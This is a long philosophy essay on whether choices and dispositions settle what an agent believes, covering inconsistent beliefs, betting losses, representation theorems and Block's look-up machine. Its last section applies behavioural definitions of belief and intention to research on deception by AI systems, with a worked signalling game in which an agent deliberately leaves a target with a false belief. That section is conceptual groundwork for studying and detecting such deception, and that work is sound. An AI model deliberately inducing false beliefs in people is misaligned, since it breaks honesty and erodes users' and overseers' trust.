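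Daniel Dennett reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about prediction. On his view, we treat something as having beliefs when we predict that it will do what is rational, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position. If it stops behaving rationally, this method stops working, and we have to predict its behaviour from facts about how it is built.

Neither argument requires perfect consistency, and Davidson explicitly allows that someone can believe each of two statements without believing their conjunction. His example is Carlos, who is about to take a driving test that he has already failed twice. Carlos has excellent evidence that he will fail again, and believes it. But the thought is painful, and the pain leads him to also believe that he won't fail. Davidson thinks Carlos can have both beliefs as long as something keeps them apart. If Carlos considered them together,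 one of them would disappear. Davidson does rule out a plainly contradictory belief, such as the belief that a man is and is not bald. He thinks nothing anyone could say or do would be good enough evidence for attributing it.

So Davidson's argument doesn't count against Lewis's description of himself, since Lewis never put his three beliefs together, but it does count against Johnston, who argues that people can have inconsistent beliefs while being aware of all of them and of the inconsistency. In one of her cases, taken from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, a smoker has just resolved for the fourth time to quit. His record is evidence that he will smoke again, but whether he does is partly up to him, and his resolution gives him a different kind of reason to believe that he won't. Johnston warns that if, out of charity, we refuse to attribute both beliefs to someone, we may end up accusing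 him of something worse. The smoker would be overconfident if he ignored his record, and if he thought about himself only as a statistician would, he might lose his sense that the outcome depends on him.

Johnston's case depends on what the smoker would say and how he would defend it, because his conduct alone doesn't prove her point. Suppose he throws away his cigarettes and also buys nicotine patches in case his resolve weakens. Someone who gave himself an even chance of succeeding might well do both, so a theory of belief based only on choices could describe him as unsure.

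### What the contradiction predicts

The worry that contradictory beliefs would explain any behaviour applies only if both guide the same choice. Egan points out that it isn't clear what someone would do if he acted on p and not-p together. Lewis behaved in some places as though Princeton were laid out one way and in other places as though it were laid out another, rather than choosing directions at random or adopting strange geometries. Egan therefore thinks we need two consistent bodies of belief and an account of when Lewis uses each, rather than a single inconsistent body. An observer can then predict that he will point across the street on Nassau Street and along the track on the train. An observer who assumes that he has only one view about the railway will get one of these predictions wrong.

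Keeping the two bodies of belief apart also avoids a problem in classical logic. Everything follows from a contradiction, so someone who believed all the consequences of inconsistent beliefs would believe everything. Some logicians respond by weakening the logic. Lewis keeps classical logic and counts a proposition as believed if it is true according to at least one of a person's fragments. A person then believes whatever follows from any single belief, because it is true according to the same fragment, but may not believe what follows only from several beliefs together, because those beliefs may belong to different fragments. Lewis can therefore say that he never believed the conjunction of his three beliefs about Princeton.

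Lewis also mentions a stricter standard, on which a person believes only what is true according to every fragment. By that standard, Lewis had no belief about which way the street or the railway ran, and believed only that they were parallel. The stricter standard is useful for predicting what he would do if we didn't know where he was, but the looser one is more informative if we did.

When Lewis noticed the conflict, he changed his mind and concluded that both ran roughly from north-east to south-west. This supports the view that he had beliefs about their directions all along. If he had merely had habits of pointing one way on the street and another on the train, he would have had nothing to correct when he discovered them.

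### The problem of deduction

The classical belief-action principle rules out someone like Lewis. On this principle, as Tom's case showed, someone who believes p always avoids an option that is worse than some alternative whenever p is true. *Questions in Action* shows that this has many consequences.

Suppose that p entails q, so q is true in every situation where p is true. If one option is worse than another wherever q is true, it is also worse wherever p is true. Anyone who believes p will therefore already avoid the worse option, and so will act in every respect as if she believed q.

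Hoek proves a similar result for conjunctions by considering two choices together. Suppose a woman believes p and believes q, but doesn't act on their conjunction. She chooses B over A, although A is better whenever p and q are both true. Someone then offers her a side bet that pays her 0.5 if p is true and costs her 4 if it is false. With invented values for A and B, the outcomes in the situations where q is true are:

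| | p is true | p is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| B and the side bet | 2.5 | −2 |

She believes p, and taking the side bet is better than refusing it wherever p is true, so she has to take it. But B with the side bet is worse than A without it in both columns, so she has chosen a worse option wherever q is true, although she believes q. Her mistake was choosing B in the first place. To act on p and on q in every decision, including combined ones, she also has to act on "p and q".

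It follows that she can't have inconsistent beliefs. If she had Lewis's three beliefs, she would have to act on their conjunction, which is true in no possible situation. Each option would then trivially count as worse than every alternative in all the situations where the conjunction is true, so she would have to avoid all her options at once.

These results concern only how she acts. To reach a conclusion about what she believes, Hoek adds the premise that anyone who has the dispositions that go with a belief, and has them because of what they believe, has that belief. Someone who identifies belief with a disposition to act can hardly reject this premise.

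If the classical principle were true, deduction would have no practical use, because someone who already acted on every consequence of her beliefs would choose no better after working some of them out. Yet most people can't solve a Rubik's cube, even though they can see all the information they need. Denying that people believe every consequence of their beliefs doesn't solve the problem, since the principle implies that they would act on those consequences anyway.

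Hoek's main example is Mandy, a criminology student in Arizona. When you ask her how many murders there were in Michigan last year, she guesses about 150. When you mention Detroit, she remembers that Detroit alone had more than 200 and realises that her guess was far too low. Hoek bases the story on an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick reported in 2002, in which one group of Arizona students estimated the number of murders in Detroit and another group estimated the number in Michigan. The median answers were 200 for Detroit and 100 for Michigan. This strongly suggests that the students who thought about Michigan didn't use what they knew about Detroit, though it doesn't show that any one student held both views, because the two groups were made up of different students.

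According to the classical principle, Mandy's belief about Detroit should have stopped her from guessing 150. Hoek says the belief guides her only when she faces the question of how many murders there were in Detroit. That question is not part of the question about Michigan, so she can have a firm answer to one and no answer to the other. When she reasons from Detroit to Michigan, she forms a view on the combined question of how many murders there were in each. This view includes the necessary truth that Michigan had at least as many murders as the Detroit in Michigan, which tells her nothing new about the world. But the combined view connects her two answers, so she won't make the same mistake again, and if she later hears a higher figure for Detroit, she can adjust her figure for Michigan. Deduction is useful because it lets her use what she knows in more choices.

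In a second version of the story, you tell Mandy that Michigan had only 120 murders. She takes your word for it and repeats the figure to a friend. She now believes that Michigan had 120 murders and that Detroit had more than 200, without believing the conjunction. Hoek can still predict that she will rely on the figure of 120 when the outcome of a choice depends on Michigan's murder count, and on the higher figure when it depends on Detroit's.

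But Hoek's theory rules out believing p in answer to one question and not-p in answer to another. Whether p is true is part of both questions, and views on a question carry over to its parts, so someone with both beliefs would have contradictory views on whether p is true, which Hoek doesn't allow. Lewis can hold his three beliefs because they answer three different questions, as long as he has no view on the directions of the street and the railway taken together. But the theory doesn't allow him to believe on the train that the railway runs north–south and on Nassau Street that it doesn't.

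The two theories therefore differ on what Lewis would say if someone on Nassau Street asked him for the compass direction of the railway. If he had an answer, Hoek would expect it to be "north–south", the same as on the train. On the fragmented account, he should say "east–west", because on Nassau Street he is using a map on which the street and the railway both run east–west.

### A certain loss

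Inconsistent beliefs can cost an agent money. Suppose an agent pays 0.70 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains, and then sells the same bet for 0.30. The agent loses 0.40 whether or not it rains, because the buyer collects any winnings.

Let p be the proposition that it will rain. The agent would have bought the bet after observing p but not after observing not-p, so it believes p when it buys. It would have sold the bet for 0.30 after observing not-p but not after observing p, when the bet would have been worth 1. So it believes not-p when it sells. If it only wants to maximise its expected winnings, it will want to buy only if its credence in rain is above 0.70, and to sell only if its credence is below 0.30.

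The loss doesn't prove the agent was irrational. It might have bought the bet with a credence of 0.8 and then heard a new forecast that lowered its credence to 0.1. Selling for 0.30 would then have been sensible, because the bet was worth only 0.10 on average. Or it might have needed cash in a hurry. To blame the loss on inconsistent beliefs, we have to assume the agent's information and desires stayed the same.

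Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.8 in rain whenever it considers buying a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and 0.2 whenever it considers selling one. It expects to gain 0.10 by buying the bet at 0.70 and another 0.10 by selling it at 0.30. Together, the two trades lose 0.40 whether or not it rains. If someone offered the agent both trades as a package, it would presumably refuse, since it would be paying 0.70 to receive 0.30. The value of the package doesn't depend on the weather, so the agent's belief about rain would be undetermined in that decision.

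There is good reason to say that the agent with two credences has conflicting beliefs about rain, rather than none. It meets the two conditions in each trade, because information about the weather would change what it does. A faulty machine that accepts every offer would make the same two trades and lose the same amount, but it doesn't meet the conditions, because it would have bought the bet even after observing that there would be no rain. We can criticise the agent for failing to coordinate its beliefs, but not the machine, which has none.

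Worsnip's account of incoherence in *What is (in)coherence?* suggests a further test. He holds that attitudes are incoherent when it is part of their nature that anyone who has them is disposed to give up at least one on becoming fully aware of having them all. For example, you would sound as if you were joking if you said that you intended to tell a friend some bad news today, that you could only do it by calling her, and that you had no intention of calling. People do fail to make such calls, but usually because they aren't thinking about the intention and what it requires at the same time. So we could show the agent its two credences side by side. If it revises one, it is behaving as believers do when they discover a conflict. If it fully understands both and goes on trading, losing 40 over a hundred rounds, it is much harder to say that these were its beliefs about rain. Worsnip allows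 that keeping incoherent attitudes may be only difficult, not impossible, so some stubbornness is compatible with belief.

An agent can also accept bets that guarantee a loss without believing both p and not-p. Before she thinks of Detroit, Mandy might pay 0.40 for a bet that returns 1 if Michigan had fewer than 150 murders. She might also sell, for only 0.05, a bet that returns 1 if Detroit had fewer than 150, because she is sure that it had more. If Michigan had fewer than 150, so did Detroit, and she must pay out the 1 she wins. She therefore loses at least 0.35 whatever the figures were, and 1.35 if only Detroit had fewer than 150. Hoek's theory implies that she would stop accepting such combinations once she connected the two questions.

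### Two fair coins

Not every inconsistency between beliefs leads to a loss of this kind. Suppose someone is about to toss two fair coins, and an agent that maximises expected value has four options. It can take 1.6 for certain, or a bet that pays 3 if both coins land heads, or one that pays 2 if the first lands tails, or one that pays 2 if the second lands tails. The table gives the expected value of each option, depending on what the agent has observed:

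| | Nothing | First is heads | First is tails | Both are heads | Not both are heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 for certain | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 if both are heads | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 if first is tails | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 2 if second is tails | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 |

The agent takes the 1.6. It would still have taken the 1.6 after observing that the first coin lands heads, but would have switched to betting on tails after observing that it lands tails. So the agent believes that the first coin will land heads and, by the same reasoning, that the second will too. But it doesn't believe that both will land heads, because it would have switched to the bet that pays 3 after observing that they do. In fact, it believes that the coins will not both land heads, because it would still have taken the 1.6 after observing that they don't.

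In a single decision, then, the agent has three beliefs that can't all be true. Closure under conjunction fails, meaning that someone can believe each of two propositions without believing that both are true. It also failed for the player who had to guess which cup hid a ball, but for each cup, her credence that the ball was not under it was two in three. Here the agent's credence that each coin will land heads is only 0.5. If we swapped heads and tails in the bets, it would believe that each coin will land tails.

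Weatherson's extra requirement of a credence above 1/2 would remove the agent's beliefs about the individual coins, but it wouldn't restore closure. If there were a hundred cups instead of three, with the same prizes, the player would still decline to guess. She would believe of each cup, with a credence of 0.99, that the ball was not under it. No minimum credence below 1 would prevent this, because we can always add more cups.

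The preface paradox is a similar problem. A careful author believes every statement in her book, but she also believes that the book contains a mistake, since most books do. If the book makes a hundred independent statements and her credence in each is 0.99, her credence that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Johnston, drawing on work by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, argues that nearly everyone is in this position about their beliefs as a whole. If she is right, people who respond well to their evidence will often have inconsistent beliefs.

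The agent with the coins, the player with the cups, the author and the homeowner each have one coherent set of credences, so nobody could use those credences to sell them a combination of bets that is certain to lose. But no single credence fits both trades made by the trader in rain bets. All five count as having inconsistent beliefs under the two conditions, so we can't tell from the conditions alone which of them have made a mistake.

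### Description, fault and the limits of attribution

An account of belief can let us attribute inconsistent beliefs to someone without excusing the inconsistency. When we say that Lewis believes on the train that the railway runs north–south, and on Nassau Street that it doesn't, we are describing what he is disposed to do. The description can be true whether or not he ought to be disposed that way. Johnston makes a related distinction between explaining how someone came to think or act as she did and assessing the justification she would give for it. Consistency matters more for assessing it, because inconsistent premises make a poor justification. To predict what people will choose, we need to know which information they will use, even if it conflicts with information they use elsewhere.

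Those who regard inconsistency as a rational fault can agree with all this and add that Lewis would have been better off with one correct map. Egan thinks even this needs qualification, because if some of your ways of forming beliefs are unreliable, it may be useful to keep their results from spreading to everything else you believe. Suppose your evidence strongly supports p. If you are divided, believing p for some purposes and suspending judgment for others, at least some of your choices respond to the evidence, whereas none would if you believed not-p for all purposes. Similarly, someone persuaded in a philosophy class that nothing causes anything may do better not to rely on that belief when he plays billiards. In these cases division is better than the alternatives actually available, although it would be better still to have reliable beliefs and use them everywhere.

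The claim that inconsistency prevents us from attributing beliefs to someone is plausible only when the inconsistency is pervasive. Davidson says that a person's beliefs must be largely consistent. Johnston agrees that there must be some limit to inconsistency, but admits that neither of them can say exactly where it lies. She suggests that a set of beliefs is less consistent the more of them one would have to remove to make the rest consistent. Lewis's three beliefs were only slightly inconsistent by this measure, because giving up any one of them would have made the other two consistent.

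For an account based on choices, it also matters whether circumstances predict which of the conflicting choices an agent will make. Lewis's answers depended on where he was, so an observer who knew his location could predict them. Suppose instead that an agent trades bets on rain a hundred times, and that some trades require a high credence in rain and others a low one. Neither the weather forecast, the time of day, nor whether the agent is buying or selling makes any difference to which credence a trade requires. Assigning each trade its own credence would only redescribe what the agent did, like an access table with too many rows. Here Davidson and Dennett have a good case for saying that the agent has no beliefs about rain.

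Severe division might also make us doubt that there is only one agent. Egan imagines a body that one agent controls during the day and another at night. If the daytime agent bought rain bets at 0.70 and the night-time agent sold them at 0.30, their shared bank account would shrink by 0.40 a day, although neither would have contradicted itself.

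## Whether choices settle what an agent believes

People with very different views about the weather can all choose to carry umbrellas. Suppose that the inconvenience of carrying one has a disutility of 2. Ann has a credence of 0.3 in rain, and getting wet has a disutility of 10 for her. Omar has a credence of 0.6, and getting wet has a disutility of 5 for him. Without an umbrella, each has an expected disutility of 3 (0.3 × 10 for Ann and 0.6 × 5 for Omar), so both take one.

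Both also meet the two conditions for believing that it will rain. Each would still carry the umbrella after observing rain, because 10 and 5 are both more than 2, and would leave it behind after observing that it will stay dry. But Ann thinks rain is unlikely and Omar thinks it is likely, and they choose alike only because her stronger dislike of getting wet exactly offsets her lower credence.

### Varying the decision

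Raising the cost of carrying an umbrella doesn't distinguish Ann from Omar, since both would stop carrying one at a cost of 3. An observer who tried every cost would learn only that credence multiplied by loss equals 3, which also fits a credence of 0.1 and a loss of 30. A decision with a different prize, such as a bet on rain, can distinguish them. Ann will pay up to 0.30 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains, and Omar up to 0.60, so at a price of 0.45 only Omar buys. Once the observer knows their credences, he can divide 3 by each to find how much each person minds getting wet.

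This works only if the prize has the same value in every situation. Clara has a credence of 0.3, like Ann, but money is worth 3.5 times as much to her on a wet day because she needs taxis. If she buys the bet at a price of q, she gains 1 − q in the rain and loses q on a dry day. On average the bet is worth

0.3 × 3.5 × (1 − q) − 0.7 × q = 1.05 − 1.75q

to her, which is above zero whenever q is below 0.60. She will therefore pay as much as Omar. In fact, they agree about every option that pays some amount x if it rains and y if it doesn't. Omar values it at 0.6x + 0.4y and Clara at 1.05x + 0.7y, which is always 1.75 times as much, so they rank all such options in the same order. No choice among them could show that he expects rain and she doesn't.

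Delaying the payments would separate them. If the bets settled next month, when today's weather no longer affects whether she needs a taxi, Clara would pay only 0.30. But the observer can't know that this is the right test without knowing why money matters more to her on wet days.

### What representation theorems secure

A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain constraints, then some combination of credences and values would produce exactly those preferences according to a given decision theory. In *Betting against the Zen Monk*, Elliott (2019) distinguishes this existence result from a uniqueness result, which shows that only one set of credences would produce them. Only the uniqueness result would let us infer an agent's credences from their preferences.

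Ramsey found a way to measure values without measuring credences first. In outline, he starts with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake and believes to degree 1/2, such as that a coin will land heads. She shows that her credence is 1/2 by being indifferent between winning a prize on heads and winning it on tails. If she is also indifferent between a day at the beach and a gamble that gives her a week in Rome on heads and nothing on tails, then the day at the beach is halfway in value between the other two. Repeating this fills in a scale, and her credence in any proposition p follows from where a bet on p falls on it:

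credence in p = (value of the bet − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of losing)

If a bet on rain is worth two thirds of the way from losing to winning, her credence in rain is 2/3.

Uniqueness requires strong assumptions. Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to situations, including an option on which she gets soaked by rain if and only if no rain falls. It also requires infinitely many situations, which she can divide as finely as she likes. James Joyce, whom Elliott quotes, calls the way such theories obtain unique representations "mostly smoke and mirrors". The theorem yields a single credence only on the assumption that each outcome has the same value in every situation. Applied to Clara's bets, that assumption would give her a credence of 0.6.

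The credence we infer from someone's choices also depends on the decision theory we assume. Suppose someone who cares only about money will pay no more than 0.25 for a bet that returns 1 if a coin lands heads. If she maximises expected winnings, her credence in heads is 0.25. But she might have a credence of 0.5 and dislike risk. Offering her a bet on tails would help to decide. If her credence in heads is 0.25, she should be willing to pay 0.75 for this bet, but if she is just cautious, she would again pay about 0.25. But paying 0.25 for each bet also fits someone whose credences in heads and tails add up to only 0.5. Elliott notes that rivals to expected utility theory allow for attitudes to risk and for credences that don't add up to 1.

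Offering more bets narrows the possibilities only if the offers change nothing else. Eriksson and Rabinowicz argue in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* that this condition may fail, because a person's credence in a proposition can differ from her credence that it would be true if she bet on it. A woman who hardly ever gambles may be almost certain that she will make no bets today, but she would be foolish to bet on it at any price, because the bet itself would make it false.

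Elliott argues that neither Ramsey nor Savage thought preferences always settle credences. Ramsey treated a credence as a cause of preferences, which an observer could measure in suitable circumstances, and both men accepted that people who violate their axioms still have beliefs. So the theorems show that preferences settle credences in some cases, given the right psychology.

Some pragmatists consider more than an agent's choices. Hedden (2015), in *Believing and Acting*, describes a version of the pragmatic account on which an agent has whatever beliefs best explain and make sense of her actions. When several combinations of credences and values recommend the same actions, the best one must also fit her evidence and emotions. If all that Clara knows about the weather is a forecast giving a 30 per cent chance of rain, then a credence of 0.3 fits her better than 0.6, even though both fit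 her bets. If two interpretations fit equally well in every respect, Hedden holds that it is indeterminate which beliefs she has. This is a sensible way to choose between interpretations, but it relies on evidence and emotions, so on this account choices alone don't settle what an agent believes.

### The monk without preferences

Eriksson and Hájek (2007), whom Elliott quotes, imagine a Zen monk who believes that Mount Everest stands on the other side of the valley and that K2 does not, but who is indifferent among all things. They argue that the monk is conceptually possible, and that any account that defines credences in terms of preferences makes him impossible. If both premises are true, all such accounts are false.

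Elliott makes the case more precise with two monks, Zee and Zed, who have different credences but are indifferent between all outcomes. Neither monk values winning a bet more than losing it, so his credence doesn't affect the bet's value to him. The two monks therefore have identical preferences, and no one could tell from those preferences that their beliefs differ.

Some people object that nobody could be indifferent between a kick in the shins and an end to suffering. Elliott replies that the argument doesn't need the monk, because ordinary decision theories also allow agents who do have preferences to share them while differing in their credences. Clara and Omar are an example, at least for bets on the weather. Elliott thinks all these cases refute only the claim that an agent's present preferences always fix her credences. The second premise is therefore too strong, since an account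 can tie credences to preferences less directly.

Under the two conditions, the monk's beliefs are undetermined. If he sits still now, he would have sat still whether he had observed that Everest is across the valley or that it isn't. A defender could reply that he would set off across the valley if he wanted to climb Everest. Braithwaite's treatment of the strawberries already had this form. But the two conditions hold the agent's actual desires fixed, so the defender has to change the account, and also assume that the monk would keep his beliefs if he acquired a desire. This assumption seems harmless for a desire to climb a mountain, but less so for a desire that would make him wish something were true.

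The monk is a problem only for accounts that define belief by choice or preference. He may still be disposed to feel surprised if he learns that the mountain is K2, and to infer that he is in the Himalayas. An account that includes such dispositions can therefore attribute the belief to him.

### The perfect actor

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block discusses a related objection to behaviourism by Hilary Putnam, who imagined a community of people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. A similar case for belief is a courtier who believes that the king is a fool, and cares more about hiding this belief than about anything else. He praises the king, takes his advice and invests in his schemes.

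The argument's first premise is that a desire to hide a belief can outweigh all of a person's other desires without destroying the belief. The second is that, while this desire lasts, the courtier has no disposition to act on what he believes. It follows that people can have beliefs without being disposed to act on them. The two conditions don't help, since he would have praised the king whether he had observed that the king is a fool or that the king is wise.

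The second premise requires a lot of the actor. Most people who hide a belief use it when nobody is looking, and a courtier who quietly moved his savings abroad would meet the two conditions in that choice. To be a perfect actor, he would have to follow the king's advice even when he was alone and doing so would ruin him. He would then seem to have come to trust the king, unless his private thoughts suggested otherwise.

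Block suggests replacing dispositions with capacities. He describes a disposition as a set of conditionals stating what the agent does given each input, and a capacity as a similar set that also mentions the agent's internal states. The courtier has the capacity to act on his belief because he would act on it if he stopped wanting to hide it. Capacities also cover the monk and people with paralysis. Replacing dispositions with capacities makes the account more plausible, but someone still has to specify, without mentioning belief, which internal states to include.

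The courtier's private thoughts matter on a different kind of account, superficialism, which holds that belief depends on behaviour, experience and related dispositions, not on underlying architecture. Schwitzgebel defends this view in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He thinks we readily attribute a belief to someone who has the right experiences but has an excuse for not acting on them, such as paralysis. The courtier's overwhelming desire also looks like an excuse. If someone felt passionately confident of something but, for no reason, had no inclination to assert it or act on it, Schwitzgebel expects our intuitions to diverge or collapse.

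### A machine that looks up its replies

Block's own example challenges the claim that the right capacities are enough. He imagines a machine that stores a list of every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. The list is finite because English has finitely many words and people can type only so much in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The programmers thought of every reply in advance, perhaps by imagining what a particular person would say.

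Block's premises are that this machine is possible in principle, that it can reply sensibly to anything anyone types, and that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He supports the last premise by comparing the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Jones's brilliant moves display the grandmasters' skill rather than his own, and in the same way the machine's replies display only the intelligence of its programmers. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

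His argument is about intelligence, so applying it to belief requires the further premise that something with no intelligence has no beliefs. Suppose someone asks the machine whether to take an umbrella and it prints "yes". It would also have printed "yes" if the person had first typed that it would certainly rain, and "no" if the person had first typed that it would certainly stay dry. If typed sentences count as observations, the machine meets the two conditions for believing that it will rain. Anyone who finds it absurd to attribute that belief to the machine should conclude that the conditions are not sufficient for belief. Weatherson's later theory, on which beliefs are inputs to deliberation, can exclude the machine because it doesn't deliberate.

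Nobody could build the machine as Block describes it. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the list could have up to (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because behaviourists were offering an analysis of a concept. That is a fair reply to a behaviourist who claims to say what belief is in every possible case, but a much weaker one to someone who offers the two conditions as a working definition for agents that exist.

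A behaviourist might add the requirement that an intelligent agent produce its replies without searching an impossibly long list. Block answers that this abandons behaviourism, because it refers to internal processing. He accepts that Martians with a very different psychology could be intelligent, and claims only that some ways of producing sensible replies are not intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, instead attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour. If that is right, an account based on behaviour can exclude the machine, but only by finding fault with replies that Block stipulates to be sensible.

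The look-up machine is a problem for every account on which actual and potential behaviour is enough for belief, including accounts that never mention choice. Schwitzgebel points out that behaviourists and interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett would have to attribute beliefs even to a lump of balsa wood if it always behaved as a believer would. His own account also requires experiences, so a machine with none could at most be a borderline believer. But if a look-up machine had all the right experiences, he would have to count it as a believer despite its architecture.

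### Stored representations

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) reject all dispositional accounts, including those that count experience. They hold that beliefs are stored representations, a view Hunter rejects, and add that the mind computes with these representations.

Their most general argument starts from the idea that a disposition to act needs a mental event to trigger it, just as a fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. If that event is the activation of a representation, they argue, then representations cause what we expect beliefs to cause. Inference strengthens the argument, because believing p and believing that if p then q can cause someone to believe q.

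Representationalists also appeal to an experiment that Bruner and colleagues reported in 1956. People told to pick the spades and clubs out of a pack of cards were much faster and made fewer errors than people told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both groups had to pick out the same cards, so their beliefs about the task were true in the same possible situations. If a proposition is a set of possible situations, they had the same belief. Representationalists can say that the slower group had to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before placing each card. A dispositionalist can say that one belief is a disposition to sort quickly and the other a disposition to sort slowly, but this only restates the result.

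In another experiment, from 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith had people do the extremely boring task of turning knobs, then asked them to tell others it had been fun. Those paid $1 to do this later said they had enjoyed the task more than those paid $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that $20 was a good reason to lie. The people paid $1 had lied for almost nothing, which conflicted with their belief that they were good people, and they removed the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun. This is good evidence that beliefs interact in ways people don't notice. It is weaker evidence that these beliefs are sentence-like, since a conflict between beliefs could cause discomfort however the mind encodes them.

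Schwitzgebel had objected that it makes no sense to ask which beliefs a mind stores. Someone who believes there are eight planets presumably also believes there are fewer than 127, but it would be odd to suppose she stores a separate representation for every such number. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that experiments can distinguish what people store from what they infer, because inference usually takes longer. They also deny that gradual forgetting is a problem, because a representation may remain stored after it becomes harder to access. The driver who keeps heading for the closed bridge can therefore have the belief but fail to access it.

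In his main reply, Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Being extraverted is just being disposed to enjoy parties, seek company and so on, whatever in the brain produces these dispositions. In a 2020 blog post, *Superficialism about Belief*, he concedes that explanations of this kind are thin. If Alyssa says that Chicago is the capital of California, he can explain her answer only by saying that it fits a wider pattern in how she acts and reacts. A representationalist can say that she retrieved a stored sentence, which would be a better explanation if it were true.

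But Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone knows it to be true. He compares the science of belief to astronomy before Newton, when people explained the motion of Mars by crystalline spheres or by vortices. Defining a planet as a body carried by a vortex would have built a mistake into the definition, so it was safer to describe only how planets move across the sky. This is a good reason for caution, but it would no longer apply if psychologists established that people store beliefs as sentences.

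Schwitzgebel has another argument that would hold even if that discovery were made. Suppose your friend Trina thinks plaid dungarees are hideous, and so does Jordan, who has the same dispositions but whose mind works quite differently. If we reserved the word "belief" for Trina's state, we would soon need a word for what she and Jordan have in common. That word would be more useful, because we usually want to know what people will do, feel and conclude, and rarely know how their minds store information. This is a persuasive argument for using the broader concept in ordinary life. Psychologists who want to explain why the two groups sorted cards at different speeds may still need the narrower one.

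### Control over what one believes

Hedden points out that, on the pragmatic account, people have some control over what they believe, because their beliefs depend partly on how they act and they can control how they act. Many philosophers would count this against the account, since people can't simply decide to believe that it will rain tomorrow.

Hedden's example involves bets on whether an atom of tritium will decay within 12.26 years, its half-life. For every n from 0 to 1, you may accept or decline a bet that pays n if the atom decays and n − 1 if it doesn't. If your credence that it will decay is x, the bet's expected value is xn + (1 − x)(n − 1) = n − (1 − x), so you should accept when n is at least 1 − x. If you accept the bets from 0.5 upwards, the best explanation is that your credence is 0.5. If you accept those from 0.25 upwards, the best explanation is that your credence is 0.75.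 (Hedden gives 0.25 here, but that would be your credence that the atom will not decay.) If your evidence and emotions fit both credences equally well, how you bet determines which one you had when you made the bets.

This differs from switching on a light in order to believe that it is on, where the action causes a later belief. You also do not carry out an intention to believe. Hedden thinks that if you had first resolved to have a credence of 0.75 and then bet accordingly, the best explanation would be that you wanted to have that credence, or to look as if you did. He admits that this part of his argument is incomplete. Someone raised to distrust scientists might see that the evidence supports human-caused climate change but remain unconvinced, and so resolve to believe in it. Her resolution does not obviously count against her having the belief.

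The control is also rare, because your evidence usually does more than a single act to settle what you believe. If you have seen many polls favouring the Republicans and still bet on the Democrats at even odds, you probably believe the Republicans will win, and you bet foolishly or out of loyalty. So the objection that nobody can believe at will doesn't refute Hedden's version of the account.

The two conditions give an agent more control over her beliefs, because they include neither evidence nor emotion. In the umbrella problem at the start, a woman whose credence in rain is exactly 0.3 is indifferent between taking the umbrella and leaving it. If she takes it, she counts as believing that it will rain, and if she leaves it, she counts as believing that it will stay dry. She could decide by tossing a coin, but it is hard to accept that the toss would settle what she believes about the weather.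 A large enough payment for leaving the umbrella would instead make her belief undetermined, because she would leave it whatever she observed.

This result disappears if we compare the probabilities of her acts instead of the acts themselves, as we do for other random choices. If she takes the umbrella half the time, her behaviour differs from what she would do after observing rain and from what she would do after observing that it will stay dry, so she has neither belief. To acquire either one, she would have to change how she is disposed to choose.

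Other accounts also leave people some control over what they believe. Ross and Schroeder hold that believing p is being disposed to treat p as a premise in reasoning. Hedden notes that, if so, people control their beliefs to the extent that they control this mental activity. By contrast, if evolution has fixed which of our internal representations are beliefs, nothing we do now can change that.

Hedden thinks this control could help to explain why we hold people responsible for their beliefs. Suppose a driver has good evidence that his brakes are failing but drives on as usual, and the best explanation is that he doesn't believe they are failing. He was free to stop at a garage, and if he had, he would have counted as believing they were failing. Hedden can therefore say that the driver was free to believe this and ought to have done so.

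## Attributing beliefs to artificial agents

Researchers who study deception by AI systems want to say that a program has deceived someone without settling whether it has a mind. But they can't easily avoid talking about belief, because on the usual definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. Starace and colleagues report that 39 per cent of the 18 papers they reviewed on deceptive algorithms in games didn't formally define deception. Sahbane and colleagues instead use definitions of belief and intention that refer only to what agents do and would do.

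Dispositional definitions of belief suit programs because researchers can run the experiments they call for. A programmer can restore a program to an earlier state, change one input and run the decision again, which nobody can do with a person. In a small game, a computer can try every possibility. Sahbane and colleagues' check for deception works out what both players believe and intend in each possible setting of a game. The war game has two settings, since the signaller can be strong or weak. In larger systems, researchers might have to test a sample of settings.

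### A behavioural definition of deception

On the definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, one agent deceives another about p when three things are true:

- the deceiver intentionally causes the target's decision
- the target believes p, and p is false
- the deceiver does not believe p

An agent intends an outcome, roughly, if the outcome is its reason for choosing its policy over some alternative. We can test this by asking whether the agent would be content with the alternative if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. In the war game, the signaller always defends, for an average payoff of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. The honest alternative, defending when strong and retreating when weak, yields 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because a retreat provokes an attack. If the target were certain not to attack, honesty would yield 3 and always defending would still yield 2.9, so the signaller would switch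 to honesty. It therefore intends to prevent an attack. A signaller that preferred defending whether strong or weak would have no reason to switch, so although it might leave the target with the same false belief, it would not do so intentionally.

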